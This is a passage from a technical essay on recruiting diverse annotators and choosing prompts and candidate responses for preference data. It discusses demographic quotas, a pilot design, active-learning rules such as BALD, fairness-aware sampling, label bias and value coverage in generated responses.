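Most of the evidence against demographics comes from attempts to predict individual annotators' labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and as a control they randomly shuffled people between groups. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the baseline or the shuffled groups. For women, for example, predictive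 accuracy on a 0–100 scale was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones.

*Beyond Demographics*, a 2025 study of five datasets, similarly found that language models predicted ratings somewhat better when given annotators' demographics and much better when given their individual identities. Homan and colleagues analyzed the larger collection that includes DICES, using a statistical model that already accounted for each rater's general strictness. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection to the model raised the explained variation only from 58.8% to 60.4%.

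But these tests measure whether a trait adds anything once the developer has labels from the person, and at recruitment the developer has none. Orlikowski and colleagues had about 22 labels per annotator, and they accept that group averages can still serve as a first guess. They also tested one trait at a time, on a broad notion of toxicity, so their result doesn't rule out larger effects for combined traits or for content about the groups themselves.

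The evidence that annotators differ by group concerns averages. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a 2026 study of people's choices between models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Ranks can exaggerate differences between groups, because models with almost equal scores swap places easily. Prabhakaran and colleagues examined offensiveness ratings from about 4,300 people in eight world regions. In six of those regions, people agreed significantly more with each other than with people from other regions.

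How well demographics predict annotators' labels also depends on the question. Across ten sets of subjective labels, Hu and Collier found that background information explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, compared with 72% for Americans' presidential votes in 2012. The figures are not fully comparable, because the voting data included people's attitudes and habits, which most of the labelling datasets lacked. Still, the gap is a reason to ask annotators about their attitudes, and it suggests that traits will predict more on questions where opinion follows party lines.

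I conclude that demographics can reasonably guide whom to recruit but are a poor way to predict what a particular recruit will choose. But only PRISM and the 2026 study involve judgements of competing AI responses. The other evidence comes from ratings of toxicity, offensiveness or safety, so the effects on preference comparisons could be larger or smaller.

### What follows for quotas

A quota guarantees that a group is present and that the developer can estimate its average. It doesn't make each member a spokesperson for the group, so a quota of three people is close to useless however many questions they answer. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If $n$ labels come from people who each give $m$ of them, and one person's answers have correlation $\rho$, the labels are worth

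$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.1$, 500 labels from 10 people are worth about 85, while 500 labels from 100 people are worth about 357. Quotas should therefore count people as well as labels, and an acquisition rule that keeps returning to the same few members of a group defeats the purpose.

Single-trait quotas can hide differences like the one between White men and White women in DICES, but quotas that combine traits quickly become hard to fill. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for about ten raters in each of twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, but the final pool had only two White millennials. A developer can usually recruit enough people to combine two traits, and should choose those traits using evidence about its own task.

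Quality filters can undo a quota. Removing raters judged careless from the DICES pool cut 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. That may be fair if the men really were more careless, but it changed the pool's gender balance. One warning sign, according to Homan and colleagues, was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters, although someone then checked each case by hand. Without that check, the test would remove people with minority views. Tests of skill have a similar effect. Scores on POPQUORN's reading-comprehension task varied with race, age and education, which Pei and Jurgens connect with unequal schooling and opportunity.

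### Different pools, opposite preferences

Developers often skip recruitment and merge existing datasets, which can contradict each other. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to break the difference between two responses into a few features that a language model could describe in words, such as "uses emojis". They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

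Informal language raised a response's chance of winning by 7 percentage points among Reddit users, and LMArena's voters liked it too, but PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, the data behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points.

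Such preferences carry over into reward models. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes, and it got only 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. After they reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly favoured unsafe answers over refusals, the score rose to 46.2%, with no loss elsewhere.

Some of LMArena's users may have different values from Anthropic's crowdworkers, but the two datasets also contain different prompts and responses. Someone who has just typed their own request has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal, while a crowdworker paid to test an assistant doesn't. In another dataset, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, the reason seemed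 to be that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts.

Adaptive selection makes it even harder to separate differences between annotators from differences between questions. If a rule sends religious questions mainly to religious annotators, nobody can tell afterwards whether an unusual pattern came from the questions or the people. Assigning questions at random first solves this problem.

### A pilot before any targeting

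No study has established the right size for such a pilot, so the numbers below are starting points based on sampling error.

1. **Record who the annotators are.** Give each person a pseudonymous ID and note how they were recruited. Ask for country, first language, age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and politics, with consent and a "prefer not to say" option. Over 95% of participants in POPQUORN's offensiveness task filled in such a questionnaire. Add a few questions about attitudes that bear on the prompts, and log the time each answer takes.

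2. **Recruit at least 30 people per group.** If 30 people each answer 20 comparisons between a blunt and a cautious response, and $\rho$ is again 0.1, the developer can detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between two groups. Eight groups would need 240 people.

3. **Give everyone a shared block.** About 20 comparisons should go to every annotator, including some on contested topics. Repeat two or three later in the session to see how often people contradict themselves. If full overlap costs too much, split the comparisons into batches and have at least three people from every group answer each batch, as in the eight-region study. With fewer than two people per group on a comparison, there is no agreement within the group to measure.

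4. **Assign everything else at random.** Another 20 comparisons per person, drawn from the full range of prompts, would bring the pilot to 9,600 labels. No acquisition rule should run yet.

5. **Measure the groups.** On the shared block, divide agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues call this the group association index. A value near 1 means the trait tells the developer little. White men in DICES scored 0.218/0.173, or 1.26. To check for luck, shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and see how often the shuffled data gives a value as extreme, then correct for the number of groups tested.

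6. **Measure the individuals.** Hold back some of each person's answers and try to predict them with a pooled model, a model that knows the person's group and one that knows the person. Include shuffled groups as a control. Models with a separate layer for each annotator need many labels per person: on one offensiveness dataset, Mokhberian and colleagues found that such a model predicted individuals worse than one that ignored identity (61.9 against 66.8). Their alternative, which learns a short numerical profile for each annotator and shares everything else, reached 69.7.

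7. **Decide what to target.** If a group's members agree with each other and differ from everyone else, set a minimum number of people and labels for that group. If people differ but groups don't, keep broad quotas and let later selection depend on individuals' own answers. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest saving money by narrowing the pool to the traits that mattered in the pilot. That is risky when the prompts are likely to change. Age made no significant difference in their analysis of DICES, yet it was the trait that moved model rankings most in the 2026 study. A developer who drops older annotators after a pilot on safety questions won't have them when the questions turn to something else.

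## Choose the prompts

After the pilot, the developer can start using an acquisition rule. Suppose the developer has a pool of a million prompts from users' conversations and enough money to label ten thousand. The rule determines how many labels go to questions about code, religion or immigration, and so how much the reward model can learn about people's views on each. The rule can rank only the prompts in the pool, so a pool taken from current users still leans towards what those users ask about.

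Each label is a choice between two responses, so a rule has to score a prompt together with a pair of responses. The simplest arrangement is to attach one fixed pair to each prompt, so that picking a prompt also picks the comparison.

### Entropy, disagreement and BALD

The best-known rules can all work from an ensemble. Let $p_t$ be the chance, according to ensemble member $t$, that a person prefers the first response, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all $T$ members. Predictive entropy measures how unsure the average prediction is:

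$$H(\bar p)=-\bar p\log_2\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p).$$

The entropy of a prediction between two outcomes is 1 bit at even odds, 0.47 bits when one outcome has a 90% probability, and zero when the outcome is certain. In uncertainty sampling, the developer labels the items whose predictions have the highest entropy.

Ensemble disagreement measures how far apart the members' predictions are, for example by their variance:

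$$V=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\bar p)^2.$$

BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They wanted to label whichever item would most reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters, $\theta$. The direct way to find it is to imagine every possible label for every candidate, refit the model each time and measure what uncertainty is left, which is far too slow. But the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric. What the label would reveal about the parameters is also what the parameters would reveal about the label, and that is easy to compute:

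$$\text{BALD}(x)=I(y;\theta\mid x,D)=H[y\mid x,D]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\,H[y\mid x,\theta].$$

Here $y$ is the label, $x$ the item and $D$ the data so far. With an ensemble, the first term is the entropy of the average prediction and the second is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The difference is large when the average prediction has high entropy but each member's prediction has low entropy, which can happen only if the members' predictions conflict. Houlsby and colleagues extended the method to pairwise preferences, using a model much like Bradley–Terry.

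Two prompts show how the rules differ. Two ensemble members contradict each other about prompt P, and both give even odds on prompt Q.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy | Variance | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Prompt Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both prompts, so its entropy is 1 bit for both and can't be used to choose between them. BALD subtracts the average entropy of the members' own predictions from that 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 0.47 bits for P and 1 bit for Q, so the BALD score is 0.53 bits for P and 0 for Q.

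Variance and BALD agree here, but they can rank prompts differently when opinion is lopsided. If the members predict 0.99 and 0.89 for one prompt and 0.55 and 0.45 for another, the variances are equal, but BALD is about five times higher for the first. BALD gives much more weight to whether 1% or 11% of people dissent than to which way a small majority leans. This makes it a better fit for a developer who cares about small minorities, provided the annotator pool contains the people who would dissent.

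BALD has two weaknesses. First, Houlsby and colleagues say that information-theoretic rules don't take into account how people will use or test the model. A rare prompt can therefore outrank a question that millions of people ask if the rare prompt is more informative about the parameters. The second weakness comes from labelling in batches. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that retraining after every label takes too long in deep learning, so developers usually select the top-scoring items together, as if their scores could be added up. Adding the scores counts the same information more than once when items overlap. Fifty rewordings of one question about abortion might all score highly, although a label on one would provide most of the information available from the other 49.

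### What happens to a contested prompt

The scores change as labels arrive. To see how, suppose the model estimates each prompt separately and initially treats every possible split of opinion as equally likely.

| Labels so far | Entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 for each response | 1.00 bit | 0.03 bits |
| 18 for one response, 2 for the other | 0.57 bits | 0.03 bits |

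Entropy is 1 bit both for a new prompt and for one on which 20 people have split evenly. If people keep splitting evenly, it will still be 1 bit after a thousand labels, so a developer who relies on entropy can keep paying for labels to estimate a percentage they already know. Houlsby and colleagues similarly complained that an older entropy method keeps selecting items with noisy labels in classification tasks.

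The BALD score is just as low for the evenly split prompt as for the lopsided one, so BALD does not rank prompts lower for being contested. It ranks prompts highest when the model's estimate of the percentage on each side is most uncertain, and a prompt drops down the ranking once that estimate is good, whatever the percentage is.

This would be fine if the developer needed only a percentage and the labels came from a representative sample. Suppose Q offers a blunt answer and a cautious one, and 90% of group A and 10% of group B choose the blunt one. If the groups are equally large, the correct overall figure is 50%. But if 15 of the first 20 labels happen to come from group A, the pooled model will estimate about 70%. BALD will still be about 0.03 bits, because the formula includes only the uncertainty from having few labels, not who gave them. The developer will then move on to other prompts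 without correcting the error.

Ranking prompts by entropy would keep Q near the top of the list, but a pooled model has no parameters that can represent the disagreement between groups A and B, so each new label only refines the average. The extra money isn't entirely wasted if the developer stored the annotators' IDs, because someone could later fit a better model to the same labels.

An annotator-aware model changes the calculation. Suppose both ensemble members have learned that opinion on Q splits evenly, but one predicts that group A prefers the blunt answer and the other predicts that group B does:

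| | Member 1 | Member 2 | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's group unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Annotator from group A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Annotator from group B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |

When the model can observe an annotator's group, a label on Q is now as informative as one on P, and a few labels will show which group holds which view. After that, BALD falls towards zero, and even entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The people and their opinions are the same for both models, but the split on Q is aleatoric uncertainty for the pooled model and epistemic uncertainty for the annotator-aware one.

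Even with an annotator-aware model, the developer can remove this benefit, perhaps without noticing. Houlsby and colleagues describe a version of BALD that separates the parameters of interest, $\theta^+$, from "nuisance" parameters, $\theta^-$, and counts only information about $\theta^+$. If a developer puts the shared reward in $\theta^+$ and the differences between groups in $\theta^-$, Q again has no value. This division therefore determines whether the developer will choose prompts to learn how groups differ.

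### Does BALD help groups with little data?

If a model performs worse on a group because it has few examples from that group, its predictions there should also be more uncertain, and BALD should select more of that group's examples for labelling without anyone specifying the group. *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?* (Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on synthetic images. The model had to tell the letter "a" from "d", and the letter's colour, red or blue, stood in for a demographic group.

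The researchers built two datasets. In one, a colour was rare, but both letters were equally common within each colour. In the other, most examples of each letter shared a colour, so a model could guess the letter from its colour and get the exceptions wrong. They labelled 50 images at a time, retrained the model after each batch, and measured its accuracy on a balanced test set once they had labelled 10% of the data.

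| How they chose images | Rare colour: accuracy gap | Rare colour: accuracy | Misleading colour: accuracy gap | Misleading colour: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 points | 88.5% | 10.7 points | 87.2% |
| Equal numbers of each colour | 2.4 points | 90.7% | 10.3 points | 86.9% |
| BALD | 2.1 points | 94.1% | 3.6 points | 91.7% |

BALD reduced the gap between the colours and raised accuracy in both datasets, although it had no information about which attribute mattered. These are averages of only three runs, but in both datasets the difference from random labelling is larger than the spread between runs.

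A quota that took equal numbers of each colour worked about as well as BALD when a colour was rare, but barely helped when colour was misleading. This is probably because the model then lacked examples of unusual combinations, which a quota by colour doesn't supply. Something similar could happen with prompts. If nearly all the Spanish prompts in a pool ask for translations, a quota for Spanish will mostly add more translation requests, while BALD could pick out the few Spanish questions about medicine.

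But Branchaud-Charron and colleagues designed their images to exclude labelling errors and aleatoric uncertainty, to study bias in isolation. The correct label for an image of an "a" is the same whoever labels it. The classifier was uncertain about rare items because they were rare, and a correct label always helped. The researchers also used a small image classifier and left large language models to future work.

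### Uncertainty bias

A developer can check whether the reward model is less sure about some kinds of prompt than others. Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, proposed a measure called uncertainty bias. They call a prediction certain if the model's confidence is at or above the median for the pool. For a group of items $r$, the measure is then

$$B_r=1-\frac{\Pr(\text{certain}\mid x\in r)}{\Pr(\text{certain}\mid x\notin r)}.$$

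If the model is certain about 30% of prompts in African American English and 60% of all other prompts, $B_r$ is 0.5. It is zero when the two shares are equal and negative when the group's share is higher.

Phillips and colleagues first tried the measure on an artificial dataset with four clusters of points, where the starting labels covered only two clusters. Uncertainty sampling selected points from the neglected clusters, and their uncertainty bias fell. They then used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. This time the bias persisted. Starting from 400 random labels, the model was still much less certain about Black people after 2,000 further queries, although they were the largest group in the data.

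The two kinds of uncertainty could explain this difference. Labels from the missing clusters gave the model information it lacked. Rearrest is hard to predict from a person's age, sex and criminal record, and if it was harder to predict for Black defendants in these data, more labels would not have closed the gap.

Phillips and colleagues also tested how long the starting labels matter. They drew 150 different starting sets of 400 people and made 1,500 queries from each. Within each racial group, higher initial bias went with higher final bias, and they concluded that the effects of the initial pool are strong and long-lasting. But initial bias explained only about a quarter of the variation in final bias among Black and white defendants, and an eighth among Hispanic defendants, which suggests a more modest effect. The order of the racial groups was much the same from every starting set,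 so the data and the model are probably the main causes of that order. However, all the starting sets were random samples, and starting labels from English-speaking programmers would be much more skewed than any of them.

$B_r$ would be easy to track by topic, language and dialect during preference data collection. Like entropy, though, it will make a topic on which people are evenly divided look neglected no matter how many labels are collected. Recalculating $B_r$ with BALD scores in place of the model's confidence would show how much of the gap more labels could remove.

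### Rules that aim at fairness directly

Another approach is to write fairness into the acquisition rule. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2021), in *Fair Active Learning*, add a fairness term to entropy. If $F$ measures a model's unfairness, $C_{t-1}$ is the current model and $C_t^{i}$ is the model after labelling item $i$, the rule picks the item with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,H(y_i)+(1-\alpha)\Big(F(C_{t-1})-\mathbb{E}\big[F(C_t^{i})\big]\Big),$$

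where $\alpha$ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. Nobody knows the label in advance, so the method refits the model once for each label the item could have, measures the unfairness each time and averages the results by how likely each label seems.

They tested the rule on two tasks, predicting rearrest from ProPublica's data and predicting from US census records whether someone earned over $50,000. With up to 200 labels and 30 random splits of the data, the rule made predictions depend much less on race or sex and kept accuracy comparable. Training a model with a built-in fairness constraint on items chosen at random, or by uncertainty alone, did not have this effect.

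There are three obstacles to using this for a reward model. The first is the amount of computation, because every step requires two refits for each candidate comparison. Anahideh and colleagues reduce the computation by shortlisting the most uncertain items and calculating the fairness term only for those. For simple linear models, they also found a shortcut that avoids refitting.

A developer also has to choose $F$. Anahideh and colleagues mainly used demographic parity, under which a lender, for example, must approve the same share of men and women. A reward model doesn't approve or reject people, so equal accuracy across groups is a more natural standard, but measuring it requires labels to check against. The labels chosen by the rule are unsuitable because they aren't a representative sample. For measures that depend on the true labels, Anahideh and colleagues set aside a small random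 sample and label it before active learning begins. Part of the pilot could serve this purpose.

The last obstacle is that the best-performing version adds a second copy of a label to the training data whenever that label turned out to reduce unfairness. This may be harmless when the label records whether someone was rearrested, but when it records a person's preference, that preference is counted twice because of what the person chose.

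Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, use a simpler rule that fits the standard of priority to the worst represented:

1. Measure the current model's loss for each group on a labelled comparison set.
2. Draw a new labelled item from the group with the highest loss.
3. Use it to update the model, and repeat.

They proved that this works when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley for training to descend into. Write $v(\theta;D_i)$ for the model's loss on group $i$ and $\bar\theta_T$ for the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. Then

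$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i v(\bar\theta_T;D_i)\Big]\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_i v(\theta;D_i)+\frac{WL}{\sqrt{T}}+2\mathcal{R}.$$

The first term on the right is the best result any model of this kind could achieve for its worst-off group. The second term shrinks as training continues; $W$ and $L$ are constants of the problem. The third term, $\mathcal{R}$, is the possible error in measuring each group's loss, and it depends on the smallest comparison set. So the guarantee is weakest when some group has very few labels in the comparison set, which is probably the situation that made the developer worry about fairness.

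In one experiment, the task was to predict whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, using 101,766 records grouped by age. The method improved results for the two oldest groups. On two smaller datasets, the worst-off group's loss fell while the other groups' losses typically rose. The worst-off group also improved in a test with a small neural network, for which the proof does not hold.

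Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that a group may be hard to predict however much data it has. This is likely with preferences, because disagreement within a group limits how accurate a pooled model can be for its members, and the rule could use the whole budget on a group that has already reached that limit. To reduce this risk, Abernethy and colleagues sample from the whole population some of the time and from the worst-off group otherwise. Measuring how far each group falls below the best accuracy achievable for it would address the problem more directly.

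Adaptive sampling needs some random exploration. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2021) found in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* that a purely greedy sampler can settle on the wrong mix of groups. An unlucky early estimate can make a group look well served, and if the developer then stops sampling that group, no new data will correct the estimate.

### When the labels are biased

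All of these methods take the labels as correct. Abernethy and colleagues warn that where labels reflect biased policing or hiring, a model that is fair by this measure can reproduce the bias. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested what happens in that case. They define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label $\tilde Y$ and the thing the developer really wants to know, $Y^*$, that is more common for one group than for others:

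$$P(Y^*=\tilde Y\mid G=g_0)\neq P(Y^*=\tilde Y\mid G\neq g_0).$$

Li and colleagues compared five strategies: random sampling, uncertainty sampling, Fair Active Learning, the adaptive method of Abernethy and colleagues, and a variant of that method that picks the most uncertain item within the chosen group. Each strategy could use only biased labels. They then scored the resulting models against both the biased labels and better ones.

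Their more realistic task was to detect offensive language in 1,471 tweets, some of them in African American English. About ten crowd workers had judged each tweet. To create a worst case, Li and colleagues kept only one label per tweet, from whichever of its workers was most biased against African American English overall. For the better labels, they used majority votes from an earlier project that had told annotators to consider context and not just particular words.

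When scored against the biased labels, the models were more accurate on tweets in African American English than on other tweets, and the gap shrank as the number of labels grew. But they were less accurate on African American English when scored against the better labels, and that gap widened with more labels. A developer with only the biased labels would have concluded that speakers of African American English were the advantaged group and that more data was helping everyone else catch up. The developer would also have judged uncertainty sampling the fairest of the five strategies, although it was the least fair by the better labels.

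The income task gave the same pattern. Li and colleagues argued that recorded income understates women's contribution, so they simulated a $Y^*$ in which women were as likely as men to count as high earners. The models seemed to favour women when judged against recorded income, but they favoured men when judged against $Y^*$, and more data made this worse.

The income result depends on an invented target, and the tweet experiment used the most biased label available for every tweet, so neither shows how large the problem would be in an ordinary project. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their better labels may contain some bias. The experiments do show how monitoring can fail. A model that has learned a consistent prejudice predicts prejudiced labels well, so it will pass every check that uses those labels.

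### Minority prompts with majority annotators

The same failure can occur when a developer looks for prompts from a minority and sends them to whoever is available. Suppose members of a religious minority ask an assistant about their own customs. One response explains the custom, and the other adds a warning that it is controversial. Among majority annotators, 80% prefer the warning, compared with 30% of annotators from the minority. If the pool is 90% majority, the warning wins 75% of the time:

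$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=0.75.$$

The reward model learns to score the warning higher by 1.10. If it had been trained on the minority's own choices, it would have scored the warning lower by 0.85. Its accuracy on these prompts is 75% when measured against the pool's labels, but 30% when measured against the minority's choices. If accuracy on all other prompts is 70%, the method of Abernethy and colleagues would class the minority's prompts as well served.

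BALD could speed up the damage. The prompts are rare, so the model starts out uncertain about them and BALD ranks them highly, as it did the rare images in the experiment with letters. Those images received correct labels, but these prompts receive the majority's opinion of the minority's customs, and the model learns that opinion more precisely as the developer buys more labels. A report that "20% of our prompts come from minority communities" would be true but misleading, because members of the majority labeled those prompts.

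A developer should therefore record whom a prompt comes from or concerns separately from who labelled it. Even with only 100 labels, each from a different member of the minority, on a random selection of these prompts, the standard error would be about five percentage points, small enough to reveal a gap between 75% and 30%.

The majority annotators in this example haven't made a mistake. The tasks in the fairness experiments have correct answers, since a letter is an "a" or a "d" and a patient either returned to hospital or didn't. For preferences, what counts as $Y^*$ depends on which of Coyne's accounts applies. Under Authority, or when labels are Evidence about a community's views, the labels can be biased even if every annotator answered honestly, because the developer asked the wrong people.

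So the finding that BALD narrows gaps between groups applies only partly to preferences. It should hold where the model does badly on a group's prompts because it has too few examples, and where annotators would broadly agree on the answer, as with a medical question in a language that is rare in the pool. There is no reason to expect it to hold where the groups want different answers. The warning from Li and colleagues probably applies more fully, since it requires only that the available annotators' labels differ systematically from the ones the developer needs.

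### Tests on preference data

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have chosen prompts adaptively, used real people's choices between AI responses and reported the results by group. Some recent systems, including that of Melikidze and colleagues, don't choose prompts at all. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* selects from a pool of pairs with different prompts, but it tests the resulting reward models using other reward models as judges and averages the results over 1,000 held-out prompts, so it doesn't show how they differ by topic or group.

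The closest tests by group appeared in October 2026. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, include entropy among their baselines, but they study whose answers to buy, using simulated personas and survey responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep a single question fixed and vary which options people compare. They measure distortion, the average satisfaction a group could get from the best fixed policy divided by what it actually gets, so 1 means no loss. Using people's ratings of four coffees to simulate comparisons, they found that distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method, which can serve different groups differently, and 1.28 with an established method that treats everyone alike. This compares learning methods, not active and random selection. They also prove that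 with $m$ options, the number of comparisons needed to guarantee every group a given result grows with $m-1$ under active selection and with $m(m-1)/2$ when pairs are random. For six options, active selection therefore needs about a third as many comparisons for the same guarantee, although this is a worst-case bound and not a measured saving.

Work on simulated control tasks, where annotators compare recordings of behaviour, also gives reason for caution. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) ran its main experiments with a simulated annotator who always preferred the higher-scoring behaviour. Its method, which chooses comparisons by ensemble disagreement, did as well as the alternatives or better in most tasks. With labels from a real crowd, none of the methods tested did better with active selection than with random selection. All of them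 predicted the crowd's choices poorly, so the test provides little evidence about which method is best. But reward models normally learn from a crowd of people who differ, and the paper leaves the case of several annotators to future work.

With so little evidence, a developer has good reason to limit the share of prompts that a selection rule chooses. A sensible but untested approach is to set a minimum number of prompts for each topic, language and dialect, draw part of each quota at random, and use BALD to choose the rest. The random part gives every prompt in the pool some chance of selection and provides a fair sample for measuring accuracy.

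Entropy is still useful alongside BALD. When a prompt has high entropy and a BALD score near zero, the model confidently predicts an even split. BALD alone would rank these prompts at the bottom. The developer can list them separately and send them to annotators from several known groups to find out whether the disagreement is between the groups or within them.

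## Generate the candidate responses

Annotators can disagree only about the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest, and the label looks like everyone else's. With only secular candidates, a developer could recruit annotators of every religion and still not learn who wants religious answers.

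The Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the gap between two scores, shows why. Suppose the score is $r(x,y)=u(x,y)+w\,v(y)$, where $v$ is 1 if a response is religious and 0 if it isn't, $w$ is how much people like that, and $u$ covers everything else. The gap is then

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)+w\,\big[v(y_1)-v(y_2)\big].$$

If both responses are secular, or both are religious, the last term is zero and the label contains no information about $w$, so collecting more labels of the same kind won't help. Active learning won't help either, because if the members of an ensemble disagree only about $w$, they make identical predictions for every such pair and BALD is zero. The finished reward model will still score religious answers, based on whatever else they share with the answers people chose.

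### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens by giving people and language models the same prompts. They used two dimensions of values that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy, diversity and equality.

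The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or a present for a five-year-old niece. For each prompt, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B generated short answers reflecting different positions on a value dimension. The researchers picked three by hand, one for each end of the dimension and one in the middle, and added the model's default answer. About 70% of these sets of four answers concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The polling company YouGov then recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each of the 15,000 participants chose their favourite answer to 20 of the prompts.

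Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices, with a traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. Scores varied widely within every country but little between countries, so national quotas alone would not have captured the variation.

Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts, and a judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

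The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so the 41% is not the share of people whom the models satisfy. Zhang and colleagues excluded the default because it usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, so including it gave one side two of the four places. But the exclusion also removes much of the evidence that people like what models ordinarily write.

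It also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of an American's 20 prompts would concern the two dimensions, and only five or six of those choices would remain. With so few, luck alone produces a wide spread of scores. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers, three times on each dimension, would have a 40% chance of scoring 0.5 or more on both. The 41% is therefore weak evidence about how many people hold values that the models don't express.

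The survey gives better evidence about the population as a whole. When people didn't choose the default, they chose traditional and survival answers roughly as often as the opposite kinds. But they were choosing among one model's versions of those values, which the researchers had selected partly because they were clearly distinct. A religious person might have a quite different idea of a good answer.

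### Asking for four answers at once

Developers usually build a candidate set by running a model several times, independently, on the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, the share of four-answer sets in which at least one answer expressed a given value. Averaged across models, coverage was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values.

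If every answer has the same chance $p$ of expressing a value, the coverage of a set of $k$ independent answers is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Coverage of 15% in sets of four corresponds to a $p$ of about 4%. If $p$ were the same for every prompt, the developer would need 23 answers per prompt to reach 60% coverage. It surely varies between prompts, so the developer would need more.

Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not consistently increase coverage. Temperature made more difference in Yang, Wenger and So (2026), *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, which compared people's answers with those of five open models on creative tasks. When the task was to list unusual uses for objects, 21% of people's answers had a close match among the models' answers at low temperature, and 50% did at high temperature. A second group of people, giving the same number of answers, closely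 matched 89%. Adding more models brought diminishing gains. The two results are compatible because extra randomness can produce another use for a rope without changing the values in an answer about marriage.

Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They gave the model a single instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one output, so the earlier answers affect the later ones. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither.

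One of their prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" With ordinary sampling, GPT-4o began all four answers with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, it gave answers that it could already produce but rarely did by default. One suggested that the user might need a break or some company, another proposed five minutes of work, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

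The judge's mistakes make the coverage figures less certain. On answers the researchers had labelled, it distinguished traditional from secular-rational values correctly 80–84% of the time, and survival from self-expression values 88–91% of the time. One false positive is enough to make a set of four count as covered. If a judge mislabelled 20% of secular answers as traditional, measured coverage would be 59% even for sets that contained no traditional answers. The 15% figure shows that this judge seldom made that mistake on ordinary answers. It may have made it more often on the new answers, whose values are more mixed, so part of the rise to 60% could be error.

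### What four training methods could learn

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better coverage makes a preference easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidates: ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B. A GPT-4o judge chose the response in each set that best expressed a target value. The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models in four ways:

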